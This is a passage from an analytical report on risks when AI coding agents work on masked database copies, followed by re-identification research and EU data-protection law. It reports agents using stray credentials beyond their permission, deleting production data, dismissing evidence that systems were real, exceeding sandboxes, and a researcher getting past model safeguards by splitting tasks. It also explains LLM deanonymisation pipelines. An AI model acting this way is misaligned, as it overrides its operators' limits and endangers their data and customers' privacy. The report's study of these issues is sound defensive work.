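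The one-in-20 figure is an assumption, so the shop would have to measure its own number of encounters. But the table shows that even a low rate may be too high. If an agent takes keys at a rate of 1%, a developer who watches it for a week will probably never see it take one and may conclude that it always asks. Over a year, the agent would take about seven keys.

Most of those uses would do little harm, and some would be helpful. An agent that uses a colleague's GitHub token usually opens a pull request under the wrong name. The damage at PocketOS was so great because the token could delete production data. The expected damage depends on how often agents find credentials, how likely they are to use them, and what those credentials allow. A team can keep credentials outside the copy so that agents find fewer of them, and issue narrow ones that allow less. It has less control over whether an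 agent uses the credentials it finds, which can change with each new model.

### When an agent misjudges what is real

Asking before using a key helps only if the agent recognises when it needs to ask. If its explanation was accurate, the PocketOS agent believed the volume belonged to staging. An agent that thinks it is working on a disposable copy has little reason to stop before deleting something.

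An agent told that it is in a copy may still be able to reach real systems. Anthropic found that Claude models acted on real systems after being told they were in an offline simulation, and that they tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real.

At Wickham Lamps, a developer could easily make a similar mistake, because the environment file in the disposable worktree contains the password to the production database. If the developer writes "this is a throwaway copy, so feel free to reset the database", the agent may empty the production tables using the password the developer gave it. Even an agent that never used anybody else's keys would do this, so better behaviour with stray keys doesn't replace checking which systems a copy's own keys open.

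A team can help by giving the agent a way to check which environment it is in. The shop could add a row to each database naming its environment, and have the reset script stop if the name is "production". The script should run this check automatically, because an agent already convinced it is in a copy may not look.

### Are over-broad permissions the real fault?

Many security specialists would focus on the token's permissions rather than the agent's behaviour. A token for managing domains shouldn't be able to delete a database, whoever holds it. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API treated the agent's request exactly like one from a person's command line or an automated build. A tired developer or a faulty script could have sent the same request.

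TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* describes how Aikido, a security company, ran Opus 4.6 in an agent program called OpenClaw against an invented gym application. The model exploited a flaw in the application's API in nine out of ten tests. TechRepublic notes that the flaw would be an ordinary security problem whether a person, a script or an agent exploited it. The result isn't a general rate, because Aikido tested only one application, with the model's extended reasoning turned off. Aikido's researchers thought more reasoning would probably lead to more refusals.

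*Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes a new way for agents to log in, sorts the causes of five documented incidents into four groups. They describe the PocketOS case well:

| Cause | At PocketOS |
|---|---|
| The agent can read a key that works from anywhere | The token was in a file on the user's machine |
| The safeguards run inside the agent they are meant to restrain | The rules were part of the agent's instructions |
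| The key permits far more than the task needs | A token for domains covered the whole account |
| The service can't tell the agent from a person | Railway handled the request like any other |

Excessive permissions are only one of these causes. The paper's incidents were chosen to illustrate different causes, so they can't show which is most common. The paper also cites evidence that long-lived keys are widespread. An analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers (programs that connect agents to other services) found that 88% needed credentials. About 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

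Narrower permissions would have limited the damage at PocketOS, but they wouldn't have solved the problem in Anthropic's GitHub case. The model needed to open a pull request, and the token it found allowed that. Even if the token had permitted nothing else, the pull request would have appeared under the wrong person's name.

Safer ways of connecting agents don't help much either if old credentials are left where agents can find them. Railway offers an MCP server that lets users choose which projects an agent can reach and uses short-lived tokens that are never stored on disk. Abdelwahab says the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, which can be true only if the agent has no other way to reach Railway. The PocketOS agent could run commands and read files, so it could call Railway's API directly with the token it had found.

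Each company also has an interest in how people explain the incident. Railway's post mentions the AI in its title, and Crane blames Cursor and Railway in his post more than his own company's decision to keep the token in a file. The disagreement matters less for other teams, because they can't retrain the model but can revoke an unneeded token today.

### A measurement that would settle the question

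*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) records each time an agent doing software repair tasks asks to read a credential store, such as a private key or a file of AWS credentials, even if the request fails. But an agent may open an environment file only to find out why a program won't start, so a request doesn't show that it meant to use a credential. Lim and Neo measured whether the agent used the credential, but didn't always give it the chance to. A better test would combine these measures and record whether the agent saw the key, whether it tried it, what it did with it, and whether it asked first.

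The key should look real but open only a dummy service that logs every request. At Wickham Lamps, it could be a database password for an empty server with a name like `shop-prod`. The agent's own login would fail halfway through an ordinary task, and a developer would be available to answer questions. The researchers could then vary two things:

- The key could belong to the developer who assigned the task, to a colleague, or to an automated production job.
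- The agent could have no rule about keys, or a rule that it may use only those in one named file.

This makes six groups. Distinguishing a 6% rate from a 3% rate takes about 750 encounters per group, or 4,500 for each model. Showing that agents almost always ask takes more encounters. If an agent finds a stray key 100 times and never uses it, the true rate could still be about 3%. To be confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the researchers would need about 3,000 encounters with no uses.

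Models would be less likely to notice the test if it ran during ordinary work. A company could place dummy keys in its developers' worktrees, with their agreement, and wait for agents to find them. Everything except the key would be real, including the task and the reason for the failed login. This would take longer than a laboratory test, because most agents would never get stuck near a key, but it would also show how often agents do.

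If agents used production keys in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters, with or without a rule, teams could reasonably worry less about stray keys of limited power. A key that can delete the only copy of a database would still be too dangerous to leave in a worktree. Teams would also need new figures whenever they changed models, because Mythos 5 used credentials or files outside its sandbox about 13 times as often as Mythos 5.2.

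## Whether masked data still identifies people, in practice and in law

Even with safer keys, the agent can still read the customer records in its copy. Masking protects those customers only if nobody can work out from the remaining data whom a row describes. Suppose Wickham Lamps has corrected its masking rules, so the agent's branch contains no real names, email addresses, phone numbers or notes. Each row still shows the customer's sex, postcode, full order history and date of birth, which the shop uses for birthday discounts. The agent may need all of this to find the discount bug.

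### How three ordinary facts single people out

Take a postcode with 20,000 residents. Over 80 years there are about 29,200 possible birth dates, and two sexes make that about 58,400 combinations. This is roughly one resident for every three combinations, so most residents share theirs with nobody. If births were equally common on every date, the proportion would be

(1 − 1/58,400)^19,999 ≈ 71%.

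Coarser dates make a large difference:

| Facts in the row, besides the postcode | Combinations | Residents per combination | Residents with a combination of their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and exact birth date | 58,400 | 0.34 | 71% |
| Sex, month and year of birth | 1,920 | 10 | 0.003% |
| Sex and year of birth | 160 | 125 | practically none |

Setting every birth date to 1 January of the real year therefore hides each resident in a group of about 125. But each further fact narrows the group, and seven yes-or-no facts that each halve it leave about one person.

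Sweeney used US census data to find that postcode, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87% of the population, as Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) recount in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. The formula above gives the same 87% for a postcode of 8,000 people.

To link a unique combination to a name, somebody needs a source that lists names with the same facts, such as a register of residents or a social media profile. A neighbour who knows that a certain person shops at Wickham Lamps has an easier task, because the combination then has to be unique only among the shop's customers. If 15 of the 20,000 residents are customers, the chance that at least two of them share both a sex and a birth date is about 0.2%.

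### Film ratings and lamp orders

Removing the birth date and postcode can still leave a customer identifiable, because a list of purchases can be as distinctive as a birth date. If the shop sells 500 products, there are about 20.7 million possible sets of three. Popular lamps appear in many orders, but a customer who has bought three unusual ones is probably the only person with that set.

*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed how to identify people in the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers, which Netflix had published without their names. The attack compares what somebody knows about a person's taste with every record, giving more weight to rarely rated films, and accepts the most similar record only if the match is good enough. Using public ratings from the Internet Movie Database, Narayanan and Shmatikov found the Netflix records of known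 users, which revealed their apparent political preferences.

Their method tolerates some errors in the data and in what the attacker knows, so adding noise to order dates and prices may protect customers less than a team expects. Location data can also identify people. Lermen and colleagues report that another group found that four points in place and time single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

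A published dataset often covers only part of the population, so an apparent match could be somebody else with the same attributes. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) tests how much protection this gives. It uses an incomplete dataset to build a statistical model of how attributes occur together, then uses the model to estimate the probability that a match for a particular person is correct.

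Rocher and colleagues tested the model on 210 populations. It scored between 0.84 and 0.97 at telling unique people from others, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They estimated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. According to TechCentral.ie, an online tool based on the work gave an 86% chance of correctly identifying someone from their gender, marital status, birth date and postcode. These figures are estimates of how often a match would be right, not counts of successful attacks. A lamp shop also seldom knows 15 such facts about a customer.

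### Language models and pseudonymous text

The Netflix attack needed structured ratings data. A person had to read a support message or forum post and search for clues to identify who wrote it, which took too long to do for thousands of people. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models can do this.

One experiment involved 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked their LinkedIn pages in their profiles. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and usernames. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named the right person in 226 cases and the wrong one in 25, and gave no answer in almost all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

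For larger experiments, they replaced the web search with a fixed set of candidates:

1. A model extracts revealing details from each person's text, such as jobs, interests and writing style.
2. A program converts these summaries into lists of numbers and finds the candidates with the most similar ones.
3. A model compares the leading candidates in detail and chooses one or declines to choose.
4. The system ranks the matches by confidence, and the researchers keep only those above a chosen level.

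In the table, precision is the share of the system's answers that were correct:

| What the system had to match | People correctly identified | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users with people on the web | 67% | 90% |
| Interviews with 33 scientists with people on the web | 27% | 82% |
| LinkedIn pages with 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 45% | 99% |
| Reddit users in one film community with 9,781 users in others | 2.8% | 99% |
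| Older Reddit comments with 10,000 sets of newer ones | about a third | 99% |

In the LinkedIn test, an adapted version of the Netflix method identified 0.1% of people at that precision. Similarity search alone identified 4.4%, so most of the gain came from the detailed comparison in step 3.

The interviews are the case most like a company's masked data, because Anthropic removed some identifying details before publishing them. Another researcher, Li, had already identified 6 of 24 scientists by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks that got around the model's safeguards. Lermen and colleagues identified 9 of 33 without splitting the work. They judged these matches by hand and couldn't fully verify them.

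The success rates probably overstate how often the system would identify ordinary users. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page may be less careful about what they reveal, and two halves of one Reddit history resemble each other more than two separate accounts would. Success also depends on the amount of text. In the film test, at 90% precision, the system identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

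A six-word delivery note gives a model little information for identifying a customer, but a long exchange with customer service may mention a job, a town and an illness. Trying to identify one customer from such text would cost $1 to $4, so trying all 40,000 would cost $40,000 to $160,000.

### Fewer opportunities in a short-lived copy

Supporters of masking can reply that none of these researchers attacked a masked development database. The Netflix ratings and the forum posts were both public, whereas few people can open an agent's branch, which may exist for only an hour. An attacker would need access during that hour, outside data about the same customers, and a reason to find out who made everyday purchases.

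Deleting the branch and restricting its network access make it much less likely that outsiders will see customer rows. These measures protect less if the rows remain in a transcript on a laptop or in the model provider's logs after the branch is deleted. At Kiddicare, attackers obtained customer data from a forgotten test site, so a team can't assume that outsiders target only production.

The argument doesn't work for the shop's own developers, because they can use the production database as outside data. Masking changed Nora Whitlock's name to Carla Munoz but kept her order number, 5001, along with the amount and the minute she placed the order. Anyone who can read production can look up order 5001 and find Nora. Replacing the order numbers wouldn't help much, since few orders share both an amount and a minute.

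A person or an agent can also identify somebody without trying to. A developer who lives in Oxley may recognise the only neighbour with a ship's lantern. While debugging a failed payment, an agent might open an old log in the worktree that lists order numbers next to real email addresses, and match them.

### Anonymous and pseudonymised data under the GDPR

If Wickham Lamps sells to customers in the EU, the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, applies. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It doesn't cover anonymous data, in which nobody can identify the people by means "reasonably likely" to be used.

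Pseudonymised data can't be tied to a particular person without additional information, which the company has to keep separately and protect. At Wickham Lamps, that information is the production database. As long as the shop can match a masked row to a real customer, the row is still personal data for the shop, even though Neon calls the branch "anonymized".

In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted draft guidance on where this line runs. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) contains three criteria. Applied to the masked branch, they give these results:

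| Criterion | A dataset meets it if | The masked branch |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | no combination of values belongs to only one person | fails, because many customers have a unique set of orders |
| No Linkage | nobody can match its records with other data about the same people | fails, because order numbers match production |
| No Inference | nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about one person | fails if, for example, a neighbour can learn what else the lantern buyer ordered |

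Data that meets all three criteria counts as anonymous. If it fails one, the company has to check whether people can still be identified. Here they can, because the order number is linked directly to a name in production.

The risk of identification doesn't have to be zero, but it has to be insignificant in practice for everyone in the dataset. If the team leaves in the one note that names Ingrid Berg, it has to treat the whole branch as personal data unless it handles that note separately. The EDPB also lists easily reversed pseudonyms as a clear case of personal data, which covers phone numbers hashed without a secret salt.

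The EDPB accepts part of the argument about limited opportunity. In one of its examples, a research institute keeps a table of patients' diagnoses under strong security and deletes the original records. Because nobody likely to obtain the table knows who is in it, the institute can rule out one way of linking it to real people. A shop can't follow this example fully because it can't delete the production records it needs to serve customers.

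The EDPB is sceptical about motives, which are hard to prove and can change. Somebody may also identify a person by accident or because circumstances force them to. The EDPB lists rogue employees, neighbours and criminals among the people to consider, though not all of them matter in every case. A contract that forbids identification can supplement technical protection, but it carries less weight than a legal ban. The EDPB adds that AI agents will probably make identification cheaper and faster, so a dataset that is anonymous today may not remain anonymous.

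### Digi and the test copy nobody deleted

In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), ruled on a test database containing real customer data. After a server failure in April 2018, Digi, a large internet and television provider in Hungary, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the problem but left the copy in place.

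In September 2019 an ethical hacker got into Digi's data on about 322,000 people. He told the company and sent it one line of its test database as proof. Digi fixed the flaw, rewarded him, deleted the database and reported the breach. Hungary's data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints (about €248,000). Among other things, it found that Digi had kept identifiable customer data for nearly 18 months without a purpose.

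Digi challenged the fine, and a Budapest court asked the CJEU how to apply two of the GDPR's principles:

- Purpose limitation: a company may not reuse personal data in a way that is incompatible with the reason it collected the data.
- Storage limitation: a company may not keep data in identifiable form for longer than it needs to.

Copying customer data into a test database counts as further processing, even inside the same company. It can still be compatible with the original purpose, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ruling in CJEU Case C-77/21 on GDPR purpose and storage limitation regulation*. Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* explains that this is because Digi, the company in the case, had collected the data to provide subscriptions and needed to correct errors to keep providing them. The problem was that Digi kept the copy after it had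 finished the tests and corrections.

This reasoning supports using an agent's branch to repair the checkout, since customers expect a working checkout, but a branch for developing a new advertising feature would be harder to justify. To judge compatibility, a company has to consider five factors: the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the data's sensitivity, the possible consequences for customers, and the safeguards. The GDPR lists pseudonymisation as a safeguard, so masking helps the shop's case even if the data remains personal.

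The ruling also makes automatic deletion legally important, because a branch that a script creates without an expiry date can start as a lawful copy and become unlawful while nobody is using it.

### EDPS v SRB and what the recipient can find out

The same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The CJEU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025) concerned the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After arranging the transfer of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to Banco Santander in 2017, the SRB invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to Deloitte, a consulting firm that had assessed whether these people would have fared better in ordinary insolvency proceedings. Each comment had a random code instead of a name,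 and only the SRB could match the codes with people.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, then received five complaints that the SRB's privacy statement hadn't mentioned Deloitte. It upheld them and reprimanded the SRB. The case fell under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but courts interpret its definitions in the same way as the GDPR's.

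The CJEU held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everybody. The comments were still personal data for the SRB, since it held the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the pseudonymisation nor identify the writers in other ways, such as by comparing the comments with other information.

Two other parts of the judgment limit what a company can gain from this:

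- If Deloitte might pass the comments on to somebody who could identify the writers, the comments would be personal data for that transfer and for the new recipient.
- The SRB's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on what the SRB knew when it collected the comments. Whether Deloitte could identify anyone made no difference.

The CJEU's 2025 press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, adds that personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who express them. The CJEU set aside the lower court's ruling in the SRB's favour and sent the case back.

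### A model provider that receives masked rows

Wickham Lamps would benefit if its model provider were treated as Deloitte was. The provider doesn't have the production database, so the shop could argue that masked rows are anonymous once the provider receives them.

Under the EDPB's draft, that argument fails in the most common case, where one company (the controller, in GDPR terms) decides why and how to process data and another (the processor) only does the work on its behalf. Both must judge whether the data is personal from the controller's perspective. In the EDPB's example, an online retailer sends extracts of its customer records to an agency for analysis. The retailer can identify the customers, so the records are personal data for the agency too. Otherwise, a company could escape its duties by outsourcing the work.

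A model provider that answers an agent's requests under a business contract looks much like that agency. If it uses the conversations for purposes of its own, such as training its next model, its position is closer to another of the EDPB's examples, in which a hospital gives patient data to an independent research institute. The institute has to judge the data from its own perspective. The results for the shop's masked rows would be:

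| Who has the rows | Whose ability to identify people counts | Personal data? |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's developers | the shop's | yes |
| A provider working only on the shop's behalf | the shop's | yes, under the EDPB's draft |
| A provider training its own models on them | the provider's | yes, unless it has no realistic way to identify anyone |

In the second case, the shop needs a data processing contract with the provider. The provider has to keep the rows secure and tell the shop about breaches, and the rules on sending data outside the EU apply. The shop should also mention this kind of recipient in its privacy notice, because the GDPR has an equivalent of the duty that the SRB was found to have breached.

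Providers could still object to the EDPB's draft guidelines. Deloitte was under contract to the SRB, yet the CJEU was willing to consider what Deloitte itself could find out. The EDPB bases its rule for processors on the GDPR's purpose rather than on a passage in the judgment. The guidelines are also not final. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the consultation ran until October 30, 2026.

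Safety monitoring is a harder case. A provider that keeps prompts for 30 days to look for misuse does so partly to protect itself and the public, so it may be a controller for that monitoring. It would then have to assess whether it could identify the shop's customers. A company with strong language models and web search can't easily claim that identifying them would take disproportionate effort, though its own access restrictions would support that claim.

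### Proposals to change the definition

Lawmakers may still change some of these rules. The European Commission proposed a new definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. In February 2026, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the new definition because they thought it would significantly narrow the concept and go against the CJEU's rulings.

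The member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the position keeps the current definition of personal data and adds an Article 25a on when pseudonymised data is personal. The law firm reads this to mean that the same data could be personal for a controller and its processors but not for an independent recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. That matches the EDPB's draft, so the position would not make the shop's ordinary contract with a model provider any easier.

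Critics see the text differently. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* cites a report by Max Schrems's privacy group, noyb, that pseudonyms such as user IDs and IP addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR. Another new article would generally make it lawful to process personal data in the context of AI. If that became law, a shop could more easily justify sending customer records to a model, but the records would still be personal data.

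None of this is in force, so the existing definition and the two judgments still apply. Negotiations with the European Parliament start only after its members agree on their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

### Consequences for real, masked and invented data

Teams that keep real data in a disconnected copy have the most legal work to do. Digi shows that EU law doesn't forbid such copies, but also why they have to be short-lived. The GDPR also requires a company to use no more personal data than it needs. If the agent can find the discount bug in 200 orders, the shop will struggle to justify giving it data on 40,000 customers.

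PCI DSS, the security standard that card companies impose on businesses by contract, has a stricter rule for card numbers. Requirement 6.5.5 prohibits a company from using live card numbers in a test system unless it protects that system like the ones that handle real payments. Wickham Lamps's payment provider handles its card numbers, so the rule should rarely affect the company. But customers sometimes type their card number into a comment field, and a database branch would copy that too.

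Masking rarely takes a useful copy outside the GDPR. The shop could make its branch anonymous only by changing order numbers, times and amounts until even its own staff couldn't match them with production, and the agent would then have little left to debug. Masking is still worth doing because it makes the copy easier to justify, and if the branch leaks, strangers get a list of lamp purchases without names, addresses or phone numbers. But the team shouldn't promise customers that the data is anonymous, since the EDPB tells companies to avoid that word while people remain identifiable.

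Hand-written records about fictional people aren't personal data, so using them is legally the simplest option. Fitting a generator to production data is less simple because it means processing real records. The EDPB warns that synthetic data can reveal facts about the people in the original data, and differential privacy is the main way to limit this.

Totals can also reveal one person's data. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company pays its six engineers €550,000 in total, and the five who form one team earn €480,000 together. The sixth therefore earns €70,000. A developer who queries production data and gives the agent only the totals should withhold counts of one or two, and check for pairs of totals that differ by a single customer.

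### Evidence and rulings still missing

The most important legal question is whether pseudonymised data is personal for a processor that can't identify anyone itself. A national court could refer this question to the CJEU, and a ruling would settle it. A dispute about a model provider would be a good test case, particularly if it also covered prompts that the provider keeps for safety monitoring. The EDPB's final guidelines and the wording of Article 25a may answer part of the question sooner. The EDPB's separate draft on pseudonymisation is also relevant, and Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* describes how the board was gathering views on it after the SRB judgment.

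Testing whether masked data still identifies people in practice requires an experiment on the kind of data that agents receive. Several shops could ask customers for permission to include their records in masked branches. Researchers would give the branches to three kinds of attacker: people with web search, AI agents with web search, and former employees who remember some customers. The customers would then confirm or deny each guess about who they are. The researchers could learn which columns cause most of the risk by varying whether the branches contain exact dates, postcodes and support messages.

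If outsiders identified none of 3,000 customers, the true rate would probably be below 0.1%. Regulators would still have to decide whether that rate is insignificant, because neither the CJEU nor the EDPB has set a threshold. A low rate would strengthen the case that masked rows are anonymous for an independent recipient, but not for Wickham Lamps, which can look up order 5001 at any time.
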